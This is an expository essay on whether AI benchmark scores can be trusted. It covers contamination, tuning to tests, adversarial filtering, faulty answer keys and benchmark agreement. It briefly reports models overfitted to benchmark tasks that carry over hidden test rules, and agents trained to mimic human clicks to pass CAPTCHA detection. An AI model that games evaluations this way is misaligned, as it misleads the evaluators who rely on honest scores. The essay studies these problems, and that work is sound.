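The best-known check for contamination used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style, matching the number of steps and the size of the answers. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another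 14 people solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes.

The largest drop in score on the new problems was about 8 percentage points. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. This pattern also suggests that the new problems weren't much harder, since harder problems would probably have lowered most models' scores.

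A lower score on new problems does not prove that a model memorised the old ones. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the new problems may be harder in some way that nobody controlled for, or that the models may have adapted to GSM8K's style. Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. One of the worst-affected models was not especially likely to generate the text. Its developers had trained it with synthetic reasoning data, which may have passed on GSM8K's solutions indirectly.

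The affected models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, solved more than half of the new problems, though it scored 6 points lower on them than on GSM8K. Its GSM8K score was too high, but most of it reflected real ability. People who argue about whether a model reasons or memorises often overlook the possibility that it does both.

Some newer models show much larger leaks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, with their answers. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

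Qin and colleagues then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points.

This adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. Their figures also make it possible to work out how ERNIE did on the questions it did not write out. On GSM8K it wrote out 80.1% of the questions, and correct answers to the others made up 17.2% of the test, so its score on those others was

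17.2 / (100 − 80.1) ≈ 86%

| Benchmark | Questions ERNIE wrote out | Original score | Score with those marked wrong | Score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | About 100% (six questions) |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the other questions, but it may have memorised some of those too without writing them out. So 17% is too low an estimate of its skill at such arithmetic, and 86% may be too high. New problems like those in GSM1k would give a better estimate.

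### Hidden and refreshed questions

*M-GATE* (2026) observes that researchers can sometimes detect a leak but can't undo it. The builders of this language benchmark keep its questions private and publish only a leaderboard and some examples. Other researchers hide their questions for a limited time. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about annual reports before the questions were on the public web. It also compared models whose training data ended at different dates, as a check. LiveBench, which Ulurmak and Kurban describe, bases its questions on recent sources.

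Some evidence suggests that new questions help. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed missing parts of test questions much less often when the questions were newly generated than when they came from existing benchmarks. The models still guessed some of the new ones correctly, possibly because the answer options followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove that a model has seen the question before.

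Hiding questions makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. The questions also don't stay completely hidden, because anyone who tests a company's model over the internet has to send them to the company. Zhang and colleagues therefore held back a few problems from GSM1k. They also promised to publish everything by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

### Tuning a model to one test

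Developers can raise a model's score without leaked questions, for example by training it on imitation questions or on the test's answer format. Evaluators can check for this by testing the same ability with a different setup, such as new instructions, another format or different software around the model. Most contestants in the 2016 Winograd competition would have failed this check. They had given their systems only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and the systems did no better than chance on new ones.

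MaxxBench, built by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, applies this check to coding agents. It makes small changes to 89 tasks from DeepSWE, such as requiring lowercase filenames. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's builders wrote its tasks from scratch to limit contamination. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison between the original and changed tasks, the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. They suspect that the models were too closely fitted to the original tasks. That is probably part of the explanation, but an extra requirement can also make a task harder for anyone. Engineers would have to try both versions to show how much harder.

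*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of test for a program written by an AI agent. The agent can see the tests that check each feature separately, but not the tests that combine features as a user would. An agent that writes code only to pass the visible tests is likely to fail the hidden ones.

Tuning can also leak a test's hidden rules to the model. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, asks for a harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. It might have learned these from a harmony textbook. But an automatic judge also found signs of hidden rules in its normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for the older Kimi K3. In an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden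 rule after they had edited the task to contradict it, which a textbook would not explain.

However, a lower score in a new setup may not be due to tuning. ARC-AGI-3's standard harness lowered scores by discarding the models' reasoning between moves. Researchers therefore need to know what else they changed before they attribute the drop to the developer's tuning.

### When a question measures different things in people and machines

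A correct answer may mean less from a machine than from a person, even if nobody has leaked the test's questions or tuned the model to them. Someone who can name every country's capital probably knows a lot of other geography too, but a program can contain only the list of capitals.

Such a test would lack measurement invariance, which requires that people and machines with the same ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly:

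P(correct | ability, person) = P(correct | ability, machine)

To check question 12, for example, researchers could select people and models that got 70% on the rest of the test. If 40% of these people and 95% of these models answer question 12 correctly, the question favours the models for some reason other than the shared ability. Perhaps the models have already read the answer, which people have to work out.

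This method uses the other questions to decide which people and models are equally able, so it cannot detect a bias that favours models equally on every question. Researchers therefore also need evidence from outside the test, because a test can seem fair to both groups and still overestimate all the models.

### Equal scores and different clicks

A May 2026 study shows how differently people and machines can reach the same score. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI agents two kinds of picture CAPTCHA. In one, they chose matching pictures from a grid, and in the other, every tile that contained part of an object.

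The two groups did about equally well (p = 0.77). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 77% of the time, so the study found no sign of a difference, though it does not prove that the groups were equally good. The groups did click differently, including in the order of their clicks and in how often they switched between rows and columns.

The CAPTCHAs were among 30 short tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology. The researchers analysed results from 97 people and 150 agent runs, 50 each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recorded how well participants did and also how they worked, such as whether a player in a card game changed decks after a loss.

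People and agents performed about equally well on 13 of the 30 tasks. For these tasks, the researchers trained a program to tell the two groups apart. When the program used information about how participants worked, its average AUC was 0.88, meaning it would rate a random person as more likely to be human than a random agent 88% of the time. When it used only their results, the average was 0.55, slightly better than chance.

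The program was trained and tested on different runs from the same three models, so it may partly have learned those models' habits. The agents also worked from screenshots and sent coordinates to software that did the clicking, and that software could have left its own traces. Three of the four authors work at a company called Proof of Human, which presumably gains if such differences prove useful.

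Agents can also learn to imitate people. Rmus and colleagues trained open models to reproduce human patterns in three text-based tasks, and a classifier then labeled an average of 66% of their runs as human, compared with less than 10% for the leading agents without this training. The trained models' rate fell to 20% when they moved to a different task. A website could therefore detect such agents for a while by changing tasks, but it would have to keep changing them, as CAPTCHA designers have done for decades.

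These differences matter for a CAPTCHA, and invisible risk scoring already uses similar ones. They usually matter much less for a test of ability. An agent that finds every bus in a grid has recognised the buses, whatever order it clicks them in, just as a calculator gets the right product without doing long multiplication on paper.

The process a machine uses does matter if it will fail on other cases. In one Winograd sentence, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. A program could choose the old house because people write about moving out of an old house more often than a new one. It would then be wrong about a story in which someone hates their new house and leaves. An unusual process is a good reason to look for such failures, but it is weak evidence that the ability is missing until someone finds them.

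### The charge of moving the goalposts

The charge is most serious when the designers chose the test themselves and said what success would mean. Levesque proposed Winograd schemas as a better test of understanding than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. After models scored above 90%, Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped Levesque develop the challenge, wrote that solving the schemas is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning".

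If designers treat every pass as proof of a bad test, no result can count in a machine's favour, and their claim that machines lack common sense can't be tested. They may also hold machines to a higher standard than people. Students practise on past papers and learn tricks for multiple-choice questions, but few teachers conclude from a good mark that a student can't do mathematics.

Some people doubted the schemas from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned in an email that researchers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for solving them without any understanding. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked whether success on the schemas alone would convince the designers that a system was intelligent. His question shows that the doubts came before any machine had passed, but designers who would have answered no should have said then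 what else they would require.

A test that samples people's ability well may sample a machine's poorly. A driving examiner watches a learner for half an hour and concludes that they can cope with thousands of other roads. This works because people who can drive on some streets can generally drive on others. A self-driving car that had memorised the examiner's route could pass the same test and crash on the next street. The examiner could fairly give such cars a different test, since the aim would still be to find out which drivers are safe.

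Kocijan and colleagues had similarly assumed that a system able to reason with the knowledge in the schemas would know much more besides, as a person would. Exams for people also rarely repeat a question in different words, as Bean and colleagues note, but language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording.

But this reply shows only that a test could be a poor sample for machines. If the car later drives well on unfamiliar streets, its pass was good evidence. Kocijan and colleagues supported their view partly with the nonsensical answers that language models often gave in 2022. Those models are several generations old, so their mistakes don't show that current models lack common sense.

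### What would settle a case

The two sides could agree on the evidence before a model takes the test. They would need fresh questions on the same ability, several formats and some real work that requires it. For a mathematics benchmark, the work might be finding errors in engineers' calculations. People should answer the old and new questions too, to show whether the new ones are harder. The drop that needs explaining is then

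(model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score)

If a model's score falls from 95% on the old questions to 83% on new ones, and people's scores fall from 80% to 76%, the model has dropped 8 points more than people have. The two sides should decide beforehand how large this extra drop must be to count as a sign of leakage or tuning, allowing for chance. An extra drop of 8 points might show that the old score was inflated, but a model that gets 83% on new questions plainly has some of the ability being tested.

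Success at real work deserves the most weight, if the model does it without a person correcting it. Most benchmarks offer little evidence of this kind. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% of the articles compared the results with those from a more realistic setting.

Agreeing on all this in advance prevents sceptics from demanding another format after a machine passes, and developers from trying ten setups and reporting only the best.

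## Whether choosing tasks that machines fail distorts the scores

Benchmark builders often pick questions because models find them hard, and such questions don't measure a model fairly, even if they are new. In adversarial filtering, builders test candidate tasks on a chosen machine and keep only the ones it fails. The designers of the Next-Gen CAPTCHAs did this, and Hume did something similar when he started his second hiring test at the point where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle. Critics say that scores on the remaining tasks partly reflect how the builders chose them.

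### How the filter works

In the simplest version, builders collect a large pool of questions, have a model attempt them all, and throw away the ones it gets right. SWAG, a 2018 multiple-choice test of common sense, used a filter of this kind, and a text-generating program wrote the wrong options. A year later, its builders released HellaSwag, which used better filter models.

A model can get a question right by luck, so AFLite, the algorithm behind WinoGrande, uses repeated trials. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the steps in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. A filter model turns each question into a list of numbers. The algorithm then trains many simple classifiers, each on a random subset of the questions, and tests them on the rest. It deletes any question that more than a set share of the classifiers get right, and repeats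 the process until few easy questions remain.

Adversarial NLI (2020) had people write questions meant to fool a model. Each question asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Writers learned immediately whether the model had answered correctly, and had an incentive to make it fail. There were three rounds, and the model in each later round was trained on questions from the earlier ones. Dynabench, a platform from 2021, lets researchers collect questions this way continuously.

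In *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a question with one exact answer qualified only if several models all failed it. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since models can guess.

### The case for filtering

If every current model gets the same 900 of 1,000 questions right, the ranking depends entirely on the other 100, and running the 900 costs money without helping to rank the models. Filtering can also remove questions that contain accidental clues. Phang and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which models trained on data filtered with AFLite did better on data from other sources. This suggests that some of the deleted questions had led models to learn shortcuts.

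The surviving questions are also hard for models that had no part in choosing them. Phang and colleagues applied AFLite to four language datasets, using 18 models as the filter, and found that stronger filters generally lowered every model's score. If filtering had kept only questions that exploit one model's quirks, the other models would have had little trouble with them. Developers also need to know where a model fails in order to improve it, and a good model fails few questions in a random sample.

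This is a strong case for using filtered questions to find weaknesses. Using them to measure the size of those weaknesses, or to rank models, is harder.

### Failures that were partly luck

A model that could solve a task may still fail it on a particular attempt, and a filter based on one attempt will keep that task. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by judging whole families of CAPTCHAs. They made about 20 pilot puzzles for each family and kept the family if Gemini 3 Flash passed less than 30% of them and people passed more than 90% of ten chosen at random.

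With 20 puzzles, the model could pass at most five. Suppose its true pass rate on some family is 40%. The chance that it passes five or fewer is

Σ C(20, k) · 0.4ᵏ · 0.6²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 5, ≈ 0.13

About one in eight such families would therefore survive. On average, the model would have passed only 22% of the pilot puzzles in those families, so they would look much safer than they are. With 100 pilot puzzles per family, fewer than 2% of such families would survive.

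Luck can make a family of puzzles look easier for people than it is, as well as harder for machines. If one person tried each of the ten puzzles, "more than 90%" means all ten must be solved. A family that people really pass 80% of the time would meet that standard 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

Testing the surviving families again can check for this. Gemini 3 Flash passed 3.2% of the final set, and no more than 18.2% in any family. A family with a true rate of 40% would rarely score that low on 20 new puzzles, so if the final puzzles were new, few if any of the 27 families can have a true rate that high. Liu and colleagues don't say in their main text whether the puzzles were new. The published pass rates imply 20 puzzles in each of the 25 script-generated families, the same number as in the pilot. The results of the other five models are better evidence, because those models weren't used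 in the selection, and four of them scored lower than Flash.

Humanity's Last Exam shows how luck affects results on individual questions. When Phan and colleagues reran the models they had used to filter the questions, the models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, although all of them had failed every exact-answer question during filtering. Part of this score comes from multiple-choice questions, which the filter allowed one model to answer correctly. The rest probably comes from questions that a model failed during filtering but answered correctly on the rerun. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design".

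### Wrong answer keys

A filter also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Take 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and a model that gets 90% of the other 950 right. It fails 95 of the sound questions. If it never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, it also "fails" all 50 faulty ones. The builders keep 145 questions, and the share with a wrong key is

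50 / (95 + 50) ≈ 34%

Nobody has added a mistake, but the share of faulty questions has risen from 5% to 34%. In general, if a proportion e of the pool is faulty and the model gets a proportion a of the sound questions right, the faulty share after filtering is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

| Model's score on sound questions | Faulty share before filtering | Faulty share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
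| 20% | 5% | 6% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% | 34% |
| 98% | 5% | 72% |

Removing the questions a model can answer does little harm when the model is weak, because most of the questions it fails are sound. As models improve, flawed questions make up a larger share of the ones they fail. A procedure that was careful enough in 2020 could produce a test made up mostly of flawed questions if it were used with a much better model.

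*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam. The question was about speculative decoding, a way to speed up language models in which one model drafts text and another decides how much of the draft to accept. It asked what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was "less than 1", because small differences in how the chip does the calculations can slightly change the results. In theory the answer is exactly 1, so a model that understood the method would have been marked wrong.

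### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. It found that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that directly conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the audit combined human review with AI analysis.

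One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. Only five atoms of it have ever been made, and predictions suggest it would be a solid. FutureHouse thought the exam's incentives had encouraged such trick questions. Contributors had to show that models failed their questions, but reviewers did not have to fully check an answer's reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes.

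Phan and colleagues responded with their own reviews, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the whole exam. The team considers this normal for expert-level questions and notes that doctors often disagree about complex cases. They add that the 18% figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. That is close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range, so much of the dispute is about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would keep updating.

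Zhai and colleagues made the most extensive corrections. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those they scored. Outside experts, AI models and in-house reviewers checked all 2,500 questions and approved 668 unchanged. The team revised another 1,143, in some cases changing only the explanation that accompanies the answer, and classed 689 as uncertain. "Uncertain" often meant that the reviewers couldn't verify an answer, especially in engineering and the humanities, so not all 689 are mistakes.

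The team then compared models' scores on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only the questions whose text or answer the team had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
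| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These figures also give a rough estimate of how many questions needed a change. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on the changed questions and 9.95 on the whole set. If the whole gain came from the changes, the changed questions made up about 26% of the set (9.95 / 38.04), and the scores of most other models give nearly the same result. Some changes only repaired notation, but every model's score on the changed questions more than doubled, so many of the faults must have affected the marking.

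The corrections raised all seven models' scores but hardly changed their ranking. The original exam therefore exaggerated how much expert knowledge the models lacked, by 8 to 12 points in most cases. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because some gains differ by about 0.7 points between the paper's text and its table.

The corrections may also favour the models. Zhai and colleagues used models to look for faults and suggest repairs, which could have moved some answers towards those that models tend to give. Two expert teams worked on the repairs independently and in-house experts made the final choice, so any such bias probably explains only a small part of the gain.

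None of these reviews shows how much of the problem the filter caused, because they examined only questions that had passed it, and experts writing at the edge of their fields would make some mistakes anyway. Phang and colleagues had an unfiltered set for comparison. In two of their datasets, five people had judged each question, and the official answer was the one that at least three had chosen. Stronger filter models left a larger share of questions on which the five had disagreed, so the filter selected doubtful answers even though nobody was trying to write trick questions.

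### A handicap for the filter model

A test built from one model's failures lowers that model's score more than other models' scores. Suppose models A and B each get 80 of 100 questions right and share 10 of their 20 failures. If the builders keep only the questions A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they scored the same on the full set. If the builders had filtered with B instead, the scores would be reversed.

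Phang and colleagues measured this with their 18 models. When the filter and the tested model shared a pretrained base, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. They trained the tested copies separately from the filter copies, so bad luck in a single run can't explain the result. Related models seem to share weaknesses, which is a reason to expect that a filter will also handicap closely related models.

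The rankings were unstable even among models unrelated to the filter. Before filtering, most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, a dataset where each question has three possible answers. With the strongest filter, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. When all the models score this close to chance, a few questions can change their order.

The questions that people wrote for Adversarial NLI had a similar effect. In the second and third rounds, people wrote questions to fool RoBERTa-Large, and it scored well below chance on them. Most other models scored about at chance, and only the largest did better. Phang and colleagues had only two models targeted in this way to study, so they draw no firm conclusion from these results.

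The largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and every model had to be trained on each task before being tested. Current models are far larger and answer questions without such training. The handicap could now be larger or smaller, because companies now train models on much of the same text, which may give unrelated models similar weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues' recent results show no sign that filtering handicapped the model used as the filter. Gemini 3 Flash filled that role, yet it came second of the six models, ahead of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. However, all six scored so low that their order means little. Humanity's Last Exam is harder to assess because its builders filtered with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Later models from these companies may share some of the same weaknesses, which would give DeepSeek and Qwen an advantage. The three companies'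 models still take the top four places in Zhai and colleagues' table, so any such advantage was too small to put a rival ahead of them.

### Chosen failures and ordinary use

Even if the answer key is perfect and none of the failures were due to chance, a filtered test can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Suppose a company's model answers 20,000 customer questions and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 1%. If the company turns those 200 into a test, the model scores 0% on it, even though it answered 99% of the customers' questions correctly.

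The company then releases a new model that gets 100 of the 200 right but fails 150 questions the old model answered correctly.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 200 chosen questions | 0% | 50% |
| Errors on all 20,000 questions | 200 | 250 |

The new model scores much higher on the test but makes more mistakes overall. A test made only of questions the old model failed can't detect this, because the new model's extra mistakes are all on questions the filter removed. The test does accurately show how far each model is from perfect on its 200 questions, which is useful to engineers trying to fix the models.

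Few benchmark builders draw their questions at random. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for even some of their questions. For 46.2%, the builders chose at least some questions by applying a rule. Such rules include adversarial filtering, but many others are harmless.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to CAPTCHAs. A website uses the same puzzles that its designers selected, so it doesn't matter that they are unrepresentative of what machines can do. The other distortions still matter to the site's owner. Attackers can choose any model, so a puzzle that defeats only the model used to select the puzzles gives no protection.

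### Remedies, and how they interact

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, so that the disadvantage doesn't all fall on one. But this can increase the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because nearly every good model fails a faulty question, while it is rarer for all of them to fail a sound one. In the earlier pool of 1,000, suppose that each filter model gets 70% of the sound questions right. Filtering with one model leaves 285 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so 15% are faulty. If the builders keep only questions that three models fail, and the models' failures are unrelated, only about 26 sound questions remain, and 66% of the test is faulty. Real models share many failures, so the increase would be smaller. Phang and colleagues also warn that using several models costs more and would still leave too many questions on which people disagree.

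Builders who use several models therefore need experts to check the surviving answers. The experts should work out their own answers before seeing the official ones, because a reviewer with only five minutes can accept a wrong answer that comes with a plausible explanation. Checking after the filter takes less work because there are fewer questions, but it has to be very thorough. If experts found and removed 80% of the faulty questions in the 145 survivors from the first example, 10 would remain among 105, which is nearly 10% and still twice the share in the original pool.

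Published answers can help experts decide which questions to check. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones do, the answer key may be wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should release each model's response to each question along with the overall score. Its authors have collected more than 10.7 million such responses. The paper calls adversarial filtering promising but says it needs more grounding in measurement theory.

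Running new trials after selection corrects for luck in the selection. When a script can generate the puzzles, designers can easily make new ones in every surviving family. For questions written by people, builders can run the filter models several more times, report how often they fail each question, and drop questions that were kept only because of one bad attempt. Phang and colleagues recommend that builders not judge a test's difficulty by the filter model's score.

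An unfiltered comparison set addresses the problem of ordinary use. Before filtering, the builders set aside a random sample of the pool, and they test every model on it as well. Alternatively, they can sample the deleted questions. If s is the share of the pool that survived, a model's score on the whole pool is

s × (score on the survivors) + (1 − s) × (score on the deleted questions)

A model might score 40% on the 145 questions the filter kept and 99% on a sample of the 855 it removed. Its estimated score on the whole pool is then 0.145 × 40% + 0.855 × 99%, or about 90%. This is a form of stratified sampling, which Bean and colleagues recommend. The builders can still use the hard questions to compare the best models, and readers can see how rare those questions were in the pool. The pool must still resemble the work people want the model to do. A pool of puzzles that experts wrote to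 defeat machines wouldn't resemble that work, even before filtering.

### An experiment to measure the distortion

Researchers could measure the size of these effects for current models by repeating Phang and colleagues' experiment with better controls. They would need several thousand new questions, and independent experts would have to agree on the answers before any model was given the questions. The researchers would then assign wrong answer keys to a known number of questions and count how many of those questions remained after each filter.

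They would then build several tests from the same pool. One would be a random sample. For the others, they would use models from different companies as filters. Each filter model would have its own test, made up of the questions it failed, and one more test would contain the questions that all the filter models failed. Every model would take every test in new runs. These models would include successors of the filter models and models from companies that had supplied no filter. To measure the handicap for a filter model's successor, the researchers would calculate how much its score fell from the random test to the filtered one. They would then compare that with the average fall among unrelated models of similar ability.

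If the successor's score fell by 30 points and the unrelated models' scores by 28, builders could largely ignore the handicap. If the successor's score fell by 45 instead, a ranking from that test would partly reflect whose model was used as the filter. The researchers should also have the models do some of the ordinary work the questions represent, and see which test best predicts their error rates. Defenders of filtering would expect the hard questions to predict differences between the best models more accurately than the same number of random ones. They could well be right even if the scores are far too low.

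## Whether old and new versions measure the same thing, and how to check

A new benchmark can rank the best models correctly and still measure something different from the one it replaced. Exam boards face this problem whenever they issue a new edition of a test, and they have worked on it for much longer than AI researchers have. In *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) call statistical adjustment essential if people expect scores from different editions to mean the same thing, and warn that an error in the adjustment can affect every candidate's score. Benchmark builders usually skip this step and publish new scores without showing how they relate to the old ones.

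### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Suppose a research group replaces its reasoning benchmark with a harder one. If both measure reasoning, the models that did best on the old one should mostly do best on the new one. Testing specialists call this agreement convergent evidence. They also look for discriminant evidence, which here would be a weaker correlation between the new benchmark and tests of other abilities, such as factual knowledge. A correlation of 0.85 between the two reasoning benchmarks is convincing evidence that they measure the same ability if the new one correlates at 0.40 with a knowledge test, but not if it also correlates at 0.85 with that test.

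In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed looking for both kinds of evidence at once by measuring several abilities with several methods and comparing all the correlations. This also shows when scores agree because the tests share a method. For example, two multiple-choice tests may rank people alike partly because some people are good at multiple choice.

Random error has the opposite effect and makes tests look less alike than they are. Even two editions of the same exam don't correlate perfectly, because luck affects every mark. Researchers can estimate what the correlation would be without this error if they know each test's reliability:

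corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of old test × reliability of new test)

Scores on the essay and the discussion post that ETS compared for TOEFL in 2023 correlated at 0.65. If each task had a reliability of 0.70, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be 0.65/0.70, or about 0.93, and the two tasks would rank candidates almost identically without that error. If each had a reliability of 0.90, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.72, and much of the disagreement between the tasks would be real.

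The correction also magnifies imprecision. With 242 people, an observed correlation of 0.65 is compatible with true values from about 0.57 to 0.72. At a reliability of 0.70, the correction changes that range to 0.81 to 1.02, although no correlation can exceed 1. A publisher that underestimates its tests' reliability will also make the tests look more alike than they are.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

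Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to find out whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing agree. The models came from 31 families, and the open ones ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Because benchmark papers describe their aims differently, the team grouped similar aims under common labels. Seventeen benchmarks had one of four capability labels: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation. The other 39 had one of seven safety labels, such as bias, refusal of harmful requests, and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

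The team then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, three models ranked differently than in HELM, an earlier large study that used the same questions but showed the models worked examples first. Three models are very few, but the disagreement suggests that changing the instructions alone can change a ranking.

Desai and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. This measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models, regardless of the size of the gaps between scores. It is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

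Benchmarks with the same capability label agreed well, but so did benchmarks with different labels. Leaving out summarisation, the average correlation was the same within labels as between them, to two decimal places. A reasoning benchmark's ranking of the models was as useful for predicting their order on a knowledge benchmark as on another reasoning benchmark. The capability benchmarks therefore had convergent evidence but almost no discriminant evidence.

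The safety benchmarks had the opposite weakness, with an average correlation within a label 0.29 lower than for capability benchmarks. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near or below zero, so a developer who replaced one bias benchmark with another could get a completely different ranking. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several things that need not correlate. Random error, which the main analysis didn't correct for, may also have lowered some of the correlations. But the correction works by division, so it would leave a correlation of zero unchanged.

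Over-refusal benchmarks worked as intended. Researchers introduced them to catch models that score well on refusal benchmarks by refusing too much, and scores on the two kinds of benchmark correlated negatively, at −0.42 on average.

### Shared methods and misleading labels

How closely two benchmarks agreed sometimes depended more on how they were scored than on their subject. Desai and colleagues tried to predict agreement between pairs of benchmarks from whether they had the same subject label and whether both used an AI judge, a language model that grades the answers. The coefficient was 0.53 for both using a judge and −0.06 for sharing a label, so there was no sign that a shared label helped. When the team distinguished three formats instead of two, both factors helped predict agreement, but format counted for about twice as much as the label.

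This result needs some caution, because the benchmarks with AI judges mostly test whether models refuse requests, so the data can't fully separate format from subject. Bias benchmarks that score race and gender separately give clearer evidence. A benchmark's race score correlated much more strongly with its own gender score than with other benchmarks' race scores, and the average correlations differed by 0.72.

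BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, may measure reasoning instead. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that improves its model's reasoning could thus appear to have made the model less biased.

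### One ability or two

Rankings of whole benchmarks can hide differences between questions, so Desai and colleagues also analysed the answers to individual questions. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, which has one parameter per question, the probability of a correct answer is

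P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, it is about 73%.

For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted this formula twice, first with a single ability estimate for each AI model across both benchmarks, then with a separate estimate for each benchmark. They compared how well the two versions predicted a held-back fifth of the answers, using AUC, which here is the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, separate estimates should hardly improve the predictions.

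| Benchmarks in the pair | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both with the same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

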